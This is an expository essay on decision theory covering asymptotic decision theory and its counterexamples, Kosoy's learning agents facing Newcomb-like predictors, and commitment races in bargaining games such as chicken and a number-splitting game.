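The agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models. A model, which Diffractor calls an embedder, is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff, possibly with some randomness. For each model there is also an imitator, the strategy-copying agent from the definition of regret-free problems, which copies whichever listed strategy looks best in that model. In each round, the ADT agent takes its estimates from the current prices of a logical inductor and does the following:

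1. It puts its own program into each model and estimates the payoff. If this differs from the payoff it expects in reality by more than a small tolerance, it discards the model for that round. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates what that model's imitator would earn there.
3. It picks the model with the highest estimate and does what the imitator for that model does.

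The agent learns its actual payoff after every round, so its estimates improve. Diffractor proves that if one of the models generates the payoffs, the two estimates in line 1 converge for that model. The agent usually drops a model that predicts too high a payoff, because it follows the model, earns less than predicted, and finds that the model no longer matches reality.

### Why it one-boxes

In Diffractor's version of Drescher's problem, the agent gets $1,000 for two-boxing, plus $1,000,000 multiplied by the market's probability that it one-boxes. Suppose the list includes a "matching model", which puts the strategy being tested everywhere the agent appears, including in the forecast. The market can easily predict what "always one-box" does, so in this model that strategy earns $1,000,000, while "always two-box" earns $1,000. The imitator copies "always one-box", and the market learns that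 it does. The matching model then predicts a payoff of $1,000,000, and the agent one-boxes if it uses this model. The market learns this too, so the agent gets the predicted payoff and the model survives the next round.

Even if the agent knows that the box is full, the comparison doesn't change, because the model computes a new forecast for each strategy. The agent also doesn't need to explore, because the market can calculate what a strategy earns in a model even if the agent never uses it.

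However, Diffractor claims that ADT one-boxes only on the condition that it learns to use the matching model. Whether it does depends on the other models on the list. One possibility is a fixed-forecast model, in which the forecast is always about the ADT agent, whatever strategy takes the agent's place. When the agent's own program is put in, the fixed-forecast and matching models return the same payoff, so both survive line 1.

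Let p be the market's probability that the agent one-boxes. The fixed-forecast model predicts a payoff of $1,000 + $1,000,000p for two-boxing, and the matching model predicts $1,000,000 for one-boxing. The agent therefore two-boxes if p is above 0.999 and one-boxes if p is below it. As with the exploring agent's threshold, traders push p towards 0.999, where they can't tell which the agent will do. The agent then one-boxes in about 999 rounds out of 1,000 and earns about $999,001 on average. The loss is small here, but the same conflict between models causes larger losses in other games.

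### Crashing into a copy

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who swerves gets 0.8, a driver who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves, and both get 0 if they crash. An ADT agent plays against a copy of itself.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* explains the worry that had put people off the theory. The agent's list might include a model, called the spoofer, in which the other driver sees the strategy being tested and adapts to it. Going straight then looks very good, because the other driver would learn to swerve. But the other driver reasons in the same way, so each in effect believes that it moves first, and both go straight.

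Diffractor replied that the agent would detect the spoofer. If both drivers kept crashing, the spoofer would keep predicting a payoff of 1 while the agent got 0. One of ADT's inventors disagreed in the comments. Line 1 puts the agent's own program into the model, which turns the spoofer into the actual game, including the crash. The two estimates then agree, so the agent does not reject the spoofer.

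Which of them is right depends on whether a model may give different payoffs to two programs that always act alike. The original ADT paper ruled this out, and under that rule the spoofer fails the test. But Drescher's predictor can treat such programs differently, because it may be able to prove what one does but not what the other does. The rule that protects the agent in chicken therefore excludes the general form of Drescher's problem.

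### A false theorem and a refuted conjecture

The original paper also claimed to prove that an imitator's long-run average payoff is at least as high as that of every strategy on its list. Diffractor found that the proof assumes that if two strategies earn the same, a mixture of them earns the same too. Suppose a game pays 1 when the agent and its opponent make the same move, and the opponent chooses independently with the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1. The paper's imitator splits its choice evenly between equally good strategies, so it matches the opponent only half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The inventor who had defended the spoofer objection accepted that the proof was wrong but thought that something like the theorem might still be true, while Diffractor considered it beyond repair.

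Diffractor instead conjectured that if every model on the list is regret-free, the ADT agent does at least as well in the long run as the imitator for any model that keeps passing the test in line 1. The September 2018 write-up left this conjecture open, but a month later *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* reported that the game of chicken is a counterexample.

The list in the counterexample has two models. In the matching model, both drivers use the strategy being tested, and the best strategy is to swerve 90% of the time, which earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the other, the opponent is always the ADT agent, and going straight is better whenever that agent swerves more than 80% of the time.

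If the agent reliably used the matching model, it would swerve 90% of the time, and the other model would predict a payoff of 0.9 for going straight. If it reliably used the other model, it would swerve about 80% of the time, and the matching model would predict a higher payoff. The agent therefore switches unpredictably, using the matching model in about 90% of rounds. Its copy uses the same model in the same round, so in the remaining 10% of rounds both go straight and crash. The agent's average payoff is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, although each model predicts 0.81.

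*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* repairs the conjecture by adding another test. The test compares what a model returns for a strategy with what it returns for the agent's own program, given that the agent does what the strategy would do. It weights the gap by the probability that the agent does this, because estimates about actions the agent almost never takes are unreliable. With this test added, the agent's average shortfall relative to the imitator for the true model shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the true model passes both tests, and that the market's estimates of the real payoff and of the imitator's earnings are right on average in the long run.

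With the repair, the agent appears to no longer succeed in Drescher's problem when the fixed-forecast model is also on the list. According to the matching model, one-boxing pays $1,000,000. But if the market gives one-boxing a probability of p, one-boxing pays only $1,000,000p. Weighted by p, the gap between these payoffs is $1,000,000 × p(1 − p), which is close to zero only if p is almost 0 or almost 1. When p is almost 1, the fixed-forecast model predicts nearly $1,001,000 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes and p falls. Once p has fallen, the matching model fails the new test. The fixed-forecast model passes at every value of p because two-boxing does pay $1,000 + $1,000,000p. The agent ends up two-boxing almost every time and earns little more than $1,000.

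A commenter on the repaired version similarly objected that doing as well as the imitator for the true model is worthwhile only if that imitator does well, and that the imitator two-boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't foresee exploration. The commenter knew of no case where the repaired agent beats an ordinary agent that uses a logical inductor.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considered this possibility earlier. ADT one-boxes because it believes that copying another agent's strategy will get it what that agent would get. A more realistic agent would notice that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in the current round, so any fix for ADT's failures might also undo its success. The essay then attributes the failures to the test in line 1 instead, but suggests that a better test would probably turn ADT into something like the ordinary agent.

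### The button that always promises to stop

ADT also needs a finite list of models, because it acts on the most optimistic model it hasn't ruled out. Suppose that a button always gives an electric shock. One model predicts a reward every time, another predicts one shock and then rewards forever, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on. After k shocks the agent has ruled out k of these models, but the next one predicts that the shocks are over. The agent therefore stops after at most 100 shocks if it has 100 such models, but never stops if it has infinitely many.

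One commenter suggested penalizing complicated models, as some learning algorithms do when they have infinitely many options. The penalty would eventually exceed the predicted reward. But it would also make the agent give up on a button that does start giving rewards after many shocks.

The agent could also lengthen the list gradually, so that it eventually considers every model. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* lists several obstacles to a proof for this case. A longer list requires stricter tests, because small errors in many models could otherwise add up to a large one. But the true model's estimates take time to become accurate, perhaps longer than any limit a program could compute in advance, so strict tests may reject the true model.

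Even with a good list, ADT chooses separately in each round. It refuses to pay in Nesov's coin-toss bet, and it can't plan a series of choices. An agent that could plan might one-box today to influence what the predictor expects tomorrow.

### Learning what fills the box

Vanessa Kosoy's approach centres on such long-run effects. The agent starts out ignorant, faces its environment for a long time, and should eventually get close to the highest reward it could have got. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy counts an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. On this view, a full specification of a decision problem must include how the agent could learn what it is supposed to know.

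Demski asked Kosoy what such an agent would do in a repeated version of Drescher's problem, with a predictor much slower than the agent. Demski suspected that it might never settle on a strategy. While the agent two-boxes, a model in which its choice controls the forecast makes one-boxing attractive, but once it one-boxes, a model in which its choice has no effect makes two-boxing attractive again. ADT has the same problem with its two models.

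Kosoy answered that it depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent converges to one-boxing. A weak predictor is simple enough for the agent to model completely, including how each choice affects later forecasts. The theory that its choices have no effect then fails, because the box is empty after the agent has two-boxed for a while. If the predictor analyzes only the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent converges to two-boxing. (Kosoy doubts that this second version is a fair problem.)

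Kosoy has also claimed that virtually any reasonable learning algorithm learns to one-box when it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from Bell and colleagues that seems to conflict with this claim. Learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best to an agent already following it. They may also fail to converge to the best policy. One-boxing isn't ratifiable if the forecast depends only on the agent's policy, because an agent that expects a full box does better by taking both boxes.

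The two claims are consistent if they concern different predictors. A predictor that sees the agent's random bits foresees every exploratory move. The agent then finds an empty box whenever it two-boxes, so it learns to one-box. A predictor that knows the policy but not the random bits leaves the box full when the agent two-boxes at random, and this misled Garrabrant's exploring agent.

### An agent that chooses how much to compute

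Kosoy also described a repeated problem in which the agent could outcompute the predictor but has reason not to. The agent is connected to a computer and may ask it to run any program for a limited time. Kosoy calls this design Turing reinforcement learning. The original example is a prisoner's dilemma, but it works in the same way with boxes:

1. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's complete internal state and any random bits the agent will use. It also knows the rest of the agent's code.
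2. The predictor simulates the agent. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too expensive for the predictor.
3. If the simulation succeeds, the predictor fills the large box exactly when the agent is going to one-box. If it fails, the forecast may be wrong. We can assume that the predictor then expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

The agent's beliefs are incomplete hypotheses, which describe some regularities in the world and leave everything else open. The agent judges a policy by what a hypothesis guarantees, so it assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open. In the long run, it does at least as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis it can learn.

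At least two true hypotheses are available here. (Kosoy lets the agent observe its own state, so that it really can learn how the predictor works.)

| Hypothesis | Best policy under it | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| If I run no expensive programs and one-box, the large box is full | Run only cheap programs and one-box | $1,000,000 |
| The forecast is this exact function of my internal state | Two-box | $1,000 |

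The exact function gives the forecast for every state, but it doesn't predict which state the agent will be in. In the worst case, the agent is always in a state for which the forecast is two-boxing. One-boxing then pays nothing, so the most the agent can guarantee itself is $1,000. The partial hypothesis leaves out nearly everything about the predictor, but it guarantees the agent $1,000,000, so the agent acts on it. No policy does better, assuming the agent can't trick the predictor into filling the box and then take both.

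Like Drescher's original agent, Kosoy's agent may know the forecast, but it cannot gain by acting against it. If it took both boxes after using the forecast in a calculation that required little compute, the predictor's simulation would include that calculation and its result. If the calculation required too much compute, the simulation would fail and the opaque box would be empty.

The limit on a program's computation plays the same role as N in Slepnev's limited predictor problem. Slepnev's agent had to prove things about its own running time, whereas Kosoy's agent learns from experience that using too much computation leaves the box empty, so it doesn't need a programmer to tell it when to stop. But its prior has to allow that running a program might have side effects in the outside world. Kosoy thinks such a prior is realistic but has a drawback, and would prefer one that favours few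 side effects.

### Guarantees instead of averages

Kosoy and Diffractor developed the use of incomplete hypotheses into a general theory called infra-Bayesianism. It is meant for worlds too complicated for the agent to model exactly, including any world that contains other agents as complex as itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of two agents that try to simulate each other.

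Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. A standard Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and averages over them. Their agent can also leave some probabilities unspecified and choose the action with the best worst case. It chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. However, their program covers only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried over between rounds. The agent also doesn't decide how much to compute, so the experiment doesn't test Kosoy's answer to Drescher's problem.

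The theory also doesn't cover every problem with a predictor. Kosoy claims that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to earn as much as functional decision theory says it should, as long as the problem is "pseudocausal". The transparent-box problem fails this condition if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. An agent that would take both boxes then never sees a full one, so it never observes the result of that choice. The theory does cover the problem if noise sometimes produces a full box anyway, or if the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

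### Impatient agents and last rounds

Repetition helps only an agent that cares about later rounds. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. Two-boxing when the box is full gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 at the next meeting. Let γ be the value today of a dollar at the next meeting. The agent should one-box if γ × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means γ is above 0.001. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year would two-box only if the meetings were more than about 135 years apart.

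Demski used agents with such steep discounting to argue that repetition misses something. At each meeting the agent prefers to two-box, but it would also like to be an agent that predictably one-boxes, and it would commit to one-boxing next time if it could. This looked to Demski like a conflict between the agent's present and later selves.

Kosoy replied that the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later, so it should two-box. If it could make a commitment the predictor could see, it would take both boxes today and still find a full box next time. Kosoy's theory is about patient agents, with γ close to 1, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

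Kosoy is right about this predictor. Its first forecast doesn't depend on what the agent is going to do, so an agent that one-boxes in the first round gives up $1,000 and gets nothing for it until the next, which leaves it worse off by its own standards. Demski agreed that two-boxing makes sense if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random, but was considering a predictor that studies the agent's code beforehand and is likely to be right the first time. A one-boxing agent would then get the million in the first round, so discounting would be irrelevant.

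Demski also raised the case of a last meeting. If the agent doesn't expect to face a similar problem again, it has no future rewards to motivate one-boxing, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. When the last round is known, the problem can spread to earlier rounds. The last box will be empty whatever the agent does in the round before, so the agent has no reason to one-box in that round either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Over 100 rounds, the agent would earn $100,000 instead of $100,000,000.

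This argument works only if the predictor reasons ahead. If the predictor instead expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, it fills the box in round 100 after seeing the agent one-box in round 99. The agent one-boxes 99 times, and in the last round it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Kosoy later acknowledged a similar limit in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players know when the game ends, mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is nearly an equilibrium in a long game, because players gain almost nothing by departing from it. But a long game's near-equilibrium doesn't help an agent that plays only once.

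Kosoy also asked how the agent could know in advance that a predictor would be right the first time. The agent might, for example, have met many other predictors, but then it would have learned from those rounds that one-boxing gets the box filled.

### Practising on smaller problems

Demski answered that an agent can get this experience by thinking. People who have just learned the rules of chess can improve by playing games in their heads. Similarly, an agent that has never met a predictor could work through many imagined problems before it faces a real one.

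Suppose the agent receives the source code of the whole situation, including the predictor and itself. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same kind, picked at random, and in each one it tries only to maximize its score on that problem. Across these problems, it can still notice that deciding early raises its score when a slower predictor is trying to predict it. It then applies this lesson to the real problem and decides to one-box while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

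This gives the agent a reason to stop thinking, which Nesov's proposal lacked, and it doesn't depend on patience or future meetings. But Demski conceded that the agent may learn the lesson too late, in which case its best option is probably to two-box.

Timing is a difficulty because practice also takes computing power. If the agent spends a tenth of its thinking time on practice and the predictor can do only a hundredth as much computing as the agent, the predictor can't reproduce the practice and would have to predict what the agent will learn from it. Demski imagined the predictor as a logical inductor, which could do this by generalizing from similar cases. That is plausible if the agent would learn the same lesson from almost any sample of small problems, but Demski gave no proof that the agent and predictor would arrive at one-boxing together.

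Kosoy liked the idea that agents can learn by examining computations, but doubted that they need formal logic to do so. Kosoy proposed studying a population of learning agents that meet in pairs. The two agents in each pair see each other's source code and then play a single game. Every game is new, but the agents gradually learn from experience how source code relates to behaviour.

Kosoy also suggested a way for a single game to resemble a repeated one. Each of two players in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which receives the other's program as input. Both programs run at the same time and must always have a current answer ready. At every step the game has a small chance of stopping, and the current answers then count as the players' moves. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate the other program, and copy that program's answers as they appear. A player gains by betraying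 such a program only if the game stops before the program reacts. If the chance of stopping at each step is small enough, two programs of this kind are in equilibrium.

The Turing reinforcement learner can also prepare for decisions before it has to make them. Suppose it has found a short program that describes its environment correctly but takes too long to run when it has to act, and that a much longer program gives the same answers quickly. To find the longer program from observations alone, the agent would need an enormous amount of data. But it can use its spare time to learn that the two programs agree, which is a purely mathematical fact, and then use the fast one. Kosoy described this as reasoning before observing and thought it could become a precise requirement for a good agent, but had not worked out the details.

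### Learning not to look

In later work, Kosoy divided such an agent into a "core", which learns and makes decisions, and an "envelope", which runs programs when the core asks it to. Kosoy calls these metacognitive agents, because they learn about the results of computations as well as about the outside world.

Kosoy's standard requires such an agent to learn regularities in what programs return, as well as regularities in the world, and to use both. This standard lies between two others. The weaker one requires the agent to do as well as possible without assuming anything about what the programs return, which is too easy because the agent would get no credit for using its computer well. The stronger one requires it to do as well as an agent that already knew every program's result, which no feasible agent can do.

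Kosoy has applied this design to a version of Drescher's problem that is closer to the original. In each round, the predictor receives the agent's state and runs a weak analysis of it. It fills the box only if this analysis confirms that the agent will one-box. According to Kosoy, an agent with a sufficiently weak core will learn to leave the envelope alone, because this makes it easier to predict. The agent could have the envelope compute the forecast, but it learns that rounds in which it does so end badly.

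Almost all of the agent's power is now in the envelope, which it can choose not to use. It can't switch off its core, so the predictor has to be able to analyze the core. Kosoy believes that some such requirement is unavoidable, because some programs must be too weak to count as predictors. Kosoy once joked about a one-line "predictor" that betrays the agent no matter what the agent does, with a comment in the code explaining that it does so only because it knows the agent will betray it.

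This argument is informal and still relies on repeated rounds. For single games, Kosoy expects that computation time can replace physical repetition, much as Demski proposed. In the hardest remaining case, an agent meets each opponent only once, can read its source code, and has to learn from meetings with many opponents how to predict behaviour from source code. Kosoy believes a solution exists but reports having only vague ideas about it.

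## When the better predictor does worse: bargaining and early commitment

The predictor in Drescher's problem has no money at stake. When the other party also wants something, it can profit from an agent's skill at prediction. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that they credit to Slepnev. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down; otherwise, neither gets anything.

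The agent can simulate the human in full. The human has only heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor, and can reason as follows:

1. The agent will foresee whatever number I write.
2. If I write n, the most the agent can get is 10 − n, so it will write that.
3. I will therefore receive n, so I should write the highest number for which this works.

That number is 9, because against a 10 the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so the human can't count on it to write 0. The human writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein say the human almost seems to have an "epistemic high ground", and they find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

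This can happen even when the agent predicts imperfectly. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2015 LessWrong post, describes a game in which a human and an agent each write a number from 0 to 3. A human who writes 1 gets $1 whether the agent writes 1 or 2. A human who writes 2 gets $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, but nothing if the agent expects a 1 and writes 2. Writing 2 pays the human more on average whenever the agent is right more than half the time. If the agent is right 60% of the time, a human who writes 2 averages $1.20 and the agent averages $0.60.

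One commenter objected that the human predicts the agent just as accurately as the agent predicts the human. The reply was that their methods differ, because the agent runs through the human's reasoning, while the human relies on a general fact about the agent, much as Drescher's predictor does. Another commenter observed that the human could get the same result by writing 9, showing it to the agent and leaving the room.

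### Winning with fewer options or less information

Readers of the 2015 post pointed out that the game resembles chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to betrayal is betrayal, so a player gains nothing by letting the other foresee it. In chicken, the best reply to a driver who will go straight is to swerve. One commenter noted that God would lose at chicken, because a driver who foresees that the other will go straight has to swerve.

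Economists knew of such advantages long before. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes a binding public bet, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the lower price by giving up the option to pay more. Myerson reports in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

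Ignorance can help in the same way. Schelling notes that a bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage, because the other side can't deter them by making a commitment. But the other side has to know that the bargainer can't receive messages. Similarly, the human in the number game benefits from being unable to simulate the agent only because the agent can see how the human will reason.

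In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Steven Brams looks for simple games in which knowing the other player's choice is a handicap. He examines all 78 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. In six of them, including chicken, an omniscient player does worse than an ordinary opponent who knows about the omniscience, and the opponent gets their best outcome. In two further games, the opponent gets only their second-best outcome, and omniscience prevents the players from reaching an outcome they would both prefer.

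Prediction can also help both players. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, identify eight games in which both players can reach a good outcome because one can predict the other. The predicted player cooperates because the predictor will probably foresee that choice and respond to it. Three of these games present the same conflict as Newcomb's problem. With Newcomb's payoffs, their formula requires the same predictor accuracy as evidential decision theory does.

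Drescher's problem combines both effects: the predictor's foresight makes the million available, and the agent's puts it out of reach.

### What Drescher's problem has in common with bargaining

In both Drescher's problem and the number game, the stronger party computes the weaker party's move and then makes its best response. The weaker party can't follow the computation, but it knows the stronger party will do this and chooses its move accordingly. The stronger party would do better if the weaker party could tell that the stronger party would not respond this way.

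But in Drescher's problem, the predictor has no payoff of its own, so the agent getting $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 is a better result at nobody's expense. In the number game, every way of splitting the full $10 is an equilibrium, and nothing in the rules makes $5 each the right answer. Any change from one split to another takes money from one player and gives it to the other.

"Always one-box" is the best policy for dealing with any predictor that can recognize it, but no policy in the number game is best against every opponent. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Slepnev concluded that there is no best player of multiplayer games. Another commenter's reason was that when a game has several equilibria and players may aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on who the other players are.

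The agent could refuse to give in, for example by writing 5 whatever it foresees. A human who knows this will also write 5, and both get $5. A human who doesn't know it will write 9, and both get nothing. If the human recognizes the policy with probability q, refusing pays $5q on average and giving in pays $1, so refusing is better if q is above 0.2. In Drescher's problem, one-boxing is better if the chance that the predictor recognizes the agent's policy is above just 0.1%.

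The agent may also face an opponent that writes 9 for some other reason. If a simple program writes 9 against everyone, refusing gains nothing, and the agent should take its $1. One commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discussed a similar case in the game of chicken, arguing that an updateless agent should swerve for a driver who has always been mad but crash into a clever driver who went mad to exploit it, since the clever driver would foresee the crash and so would not go mad.

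Another commenter replied that existing updateless agents don't do this. A person could beat a far more powerful proof-based agent at chicken just by going straight, because the agent would swerve after proving that the person goes straight. To go straight itself, the agent would have to be logically updateless and ignore that proof when it decides.

### When both players commit early

An agent that chooses its policy early can avoid this weakness. It can decide to write 9 before it works out what its opponent will do. If the opponent then simulates the agent and responds as well as it can, the agent gets $9.

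Now suppose that both players do this. The table shows what each pair of numbers pays, with the first player's payoff first:

| | Second player writes 1 | Second player writes 5 | Second player writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| First player writes 5 | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| First player writes 9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Each player expects the other to work out its policy and give in, so each adopts the policy "write 9, whatever I learn later". Each then simulates the other and discovers that its opponent will also write 9. Either could still get $1 by writing 1, but its policy rules this out, so both get nothing.

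Schelling described the same danger in bargaining by letter. If an offer becomes binding when its author signs it, two people can sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives.

Committing early can still be a reasonable gamble. Suppose that a fraction r of players commit to writing 9, while the rest wait and respond, and that two players who wait get $5 each. A player who waits gets $1 from a committed opponent, so waiting averages $5 − $4r. Committing pays $9 against a player who waits and nothing against another who has committed, so it averages $9 − $9r. Committing is better until r reaches 0.8, where both choices average $1.80. If nobody committed, everyone would get $5.

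Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this kind of situation a commitment race. It arises among agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who will probably give in and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. "Before" again refers to the order of reasoning, because an agent gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it decides.

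The players don't have to be greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each resolve to punish bullying, but they define it by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the highest product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Ideas of a fair split can clash. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $10, and Bob has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is $10 for Ann and $5 for Bob, so Ann gets $6.67 and Bob gets $3.33. If Ann insists on $6.67 and Bob on $5, their demands add up to $11.67, and both get nothing. Each would have preferred the other's split to getting nothing.

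In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee such an outcome. He replies that they would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing first, and would therefore commit sooner than is good for them as a group, when they know less. He also considers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats, and replies that an artificial agent can bind itself more easily than a person can, by altering its own code. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

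The argument also requires the opponent to learn of a commitment before making its own. Otherwise, committing to a 9 brings no advantage. The risk of a clash remains, so an agent that expects most others to have committed should wait.

### Updateless agents in games

Two months before Kokotajlo's post, Demski described a similar race in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. The earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* had left open how agents that choose policies early would play against each other. In the newer post, Demski argued that updateless decision theory lacks the concepts to deal with such games.

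An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that others have to respond to its policy. This works when the others do respond. But two updateless agents each try to choose a policy before learning what the other will do. Demski compares this to people writing their decisions on slips of paper with "no peeking", and calls it a race to make the most uninformed decision. Choosing a policy this early is also harder than choosing an action later, because a policy is more complicated and the agents have less time.

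Players need some way to learn which equilibrium they are in, and in most accounts they learn it from repeated play, real or imagined. Demski thinks that even agents that search for proofs do something similar. One such agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. A standard method for working out what this agent does proceeds in rounds, and counts a statement as provable in a given round if it held in every earlier one. The agent then behaves like a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other player defects once.

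Agents that learn can still end up with a bad outcome, since a repeated game usually has many equilibria, including very bad ones. But an agent that refuses to learn has even less information to work with. A single updateless agent can coordinate with its possible later selves because they all start from the same prior beliefs. Two separate agents may start from different priors, and if each sets aside what it knows, that includes what it knows about the other's prior.

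Demski considers Drescher's problem a simple example of how trouble with logical uncertainty and trouble with games are connected. This diagnosis is convincing for the number game, where two early policies can clash. It applies less well to Drescher's problem, where adopting a one-boxing policy early requires nothing of anyone else. The agent only needs to know enough early on to see that the predictor will recognize its policy.

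### What an agent gives up by not learning

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an agent cannot have all the benefits of both learning and ignoring what it learns. Free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent acting alone, because the agent can always ignore it. But an agent that learns a digit of pi and acts on it can no longer coordinate with the versions of itself it had imagined in worlds where the digit is different.

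The number game can illustrate the size of the trade-off. Suppose that some opponents are fixed programs that write 1, 5 or 9 with equal probability. The others are exploiters, who write 9 against an agent that will give in but give in themselves to an agent that has committed. The agent's average payoffs are:

| Agent's policy | Against fixed programs | Against exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| Find out the opponent's number and take the rest | $5.00 | $1.00 |
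| Always write 5 | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| Always write 9 | $3.00 | $9.00 |

Among these policies, finding out is best if fewer than one in five opponents are exploiters, and always writing 9 is best if more are. The agent has to estimate this proportion before it investigates its opponent. If its estimate is poor, it may lose more by committing than it would have lost to exploiters. The agent may also be wrong to expect exploiters to give in.

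A commenter replied to Soto that a rational agent should never have to fear information, since it can be updateless about what it learns. In this example, the agent could find out which kind of opponent it faces, then claim the rest against a fixed program and write 5 against an exploiter. If exploiters can recognize this policy, the agent averages $5 against both kinds of opponent.

The reply is correct for an agent that has already thought of this policy and can tell exploiters from fixed programs. But a realistic agent's early beliefs may be too crude to include exploiters. An exploiter also has a reason to disguise itself as a fixed program, or to become one.

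### Commitments with conditions

An agent can make its commitment depend on what the other player does. One suggestion is that it should reward others most when they visibly do their part in an outcome it considers good for everyone. In the number game, the agent could write 5 against anyone who writes 5 or less, and make larger numbers less profitable than writing 5 without always refusing them. If it accepts a 9 with a probability of 0.55, the opponent averages $4.95, slightly less than by writing 5. The agent averages $0.55 against a 9, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing.

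This also helps when agents disagree about what is fair. Suppose that Bob accepts Ann's demand for $6.67 with a probability of 0.74. Ann then averages about $4.94, so she gains nothing by asking for more than the $5 that Bob considers fair. They still reach a deal about three times out of four, whereas they would never reach one if both committed rigidly to their own standards. However, Bob can respond this way only after he learns what Ann demands, and an agent in a commitment race has a reason to avoid learning that.

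Another proposal is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each player would confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others decided. Two players who had both announced 9 could then back down. But each would still prefer the other to do so, and a player who never agreed to the delay could commit immediately.

A policy can also leave room for ideas that the agent hasn't had yet. Under a 2023 proposal called open-minded updatelessness, an agent that thinks of a new possibility follows the policy it would have chosen at the start had it known of that possibility. If Bob had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he could reconsider his demand when Ann explained it, without having to treat her commitment to it as a reason to give in. But Bob may find it hard to separate a new idea from news about Ann, and Ann can choose which ideas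 to tell him about.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first took the opposite approach, arguing that a player can easily resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it has committed. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days and now makes the more modest claim that, if both sides race, the proposed scheme stops a slight overlap in their demands from escalating into disaster.

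Research on "safe Pareto improvements", for which the Center on Long-Term Risk published an agenda in April 2026, aims to make clashes less harmful without first settling who should get what. For example, the players could agree to receive $1 each if their numbers add up to more than 10, but to choose their numbers as if they would still get nothing in that case. Without the second condition, the guaranteed $1 would make it less risky to write 9. If both players keep to the agreement, neither can end up with less than without it, and if both write 9, they get $1 each. They still have to make this agreement before either commits to ignoring the other's proposals.
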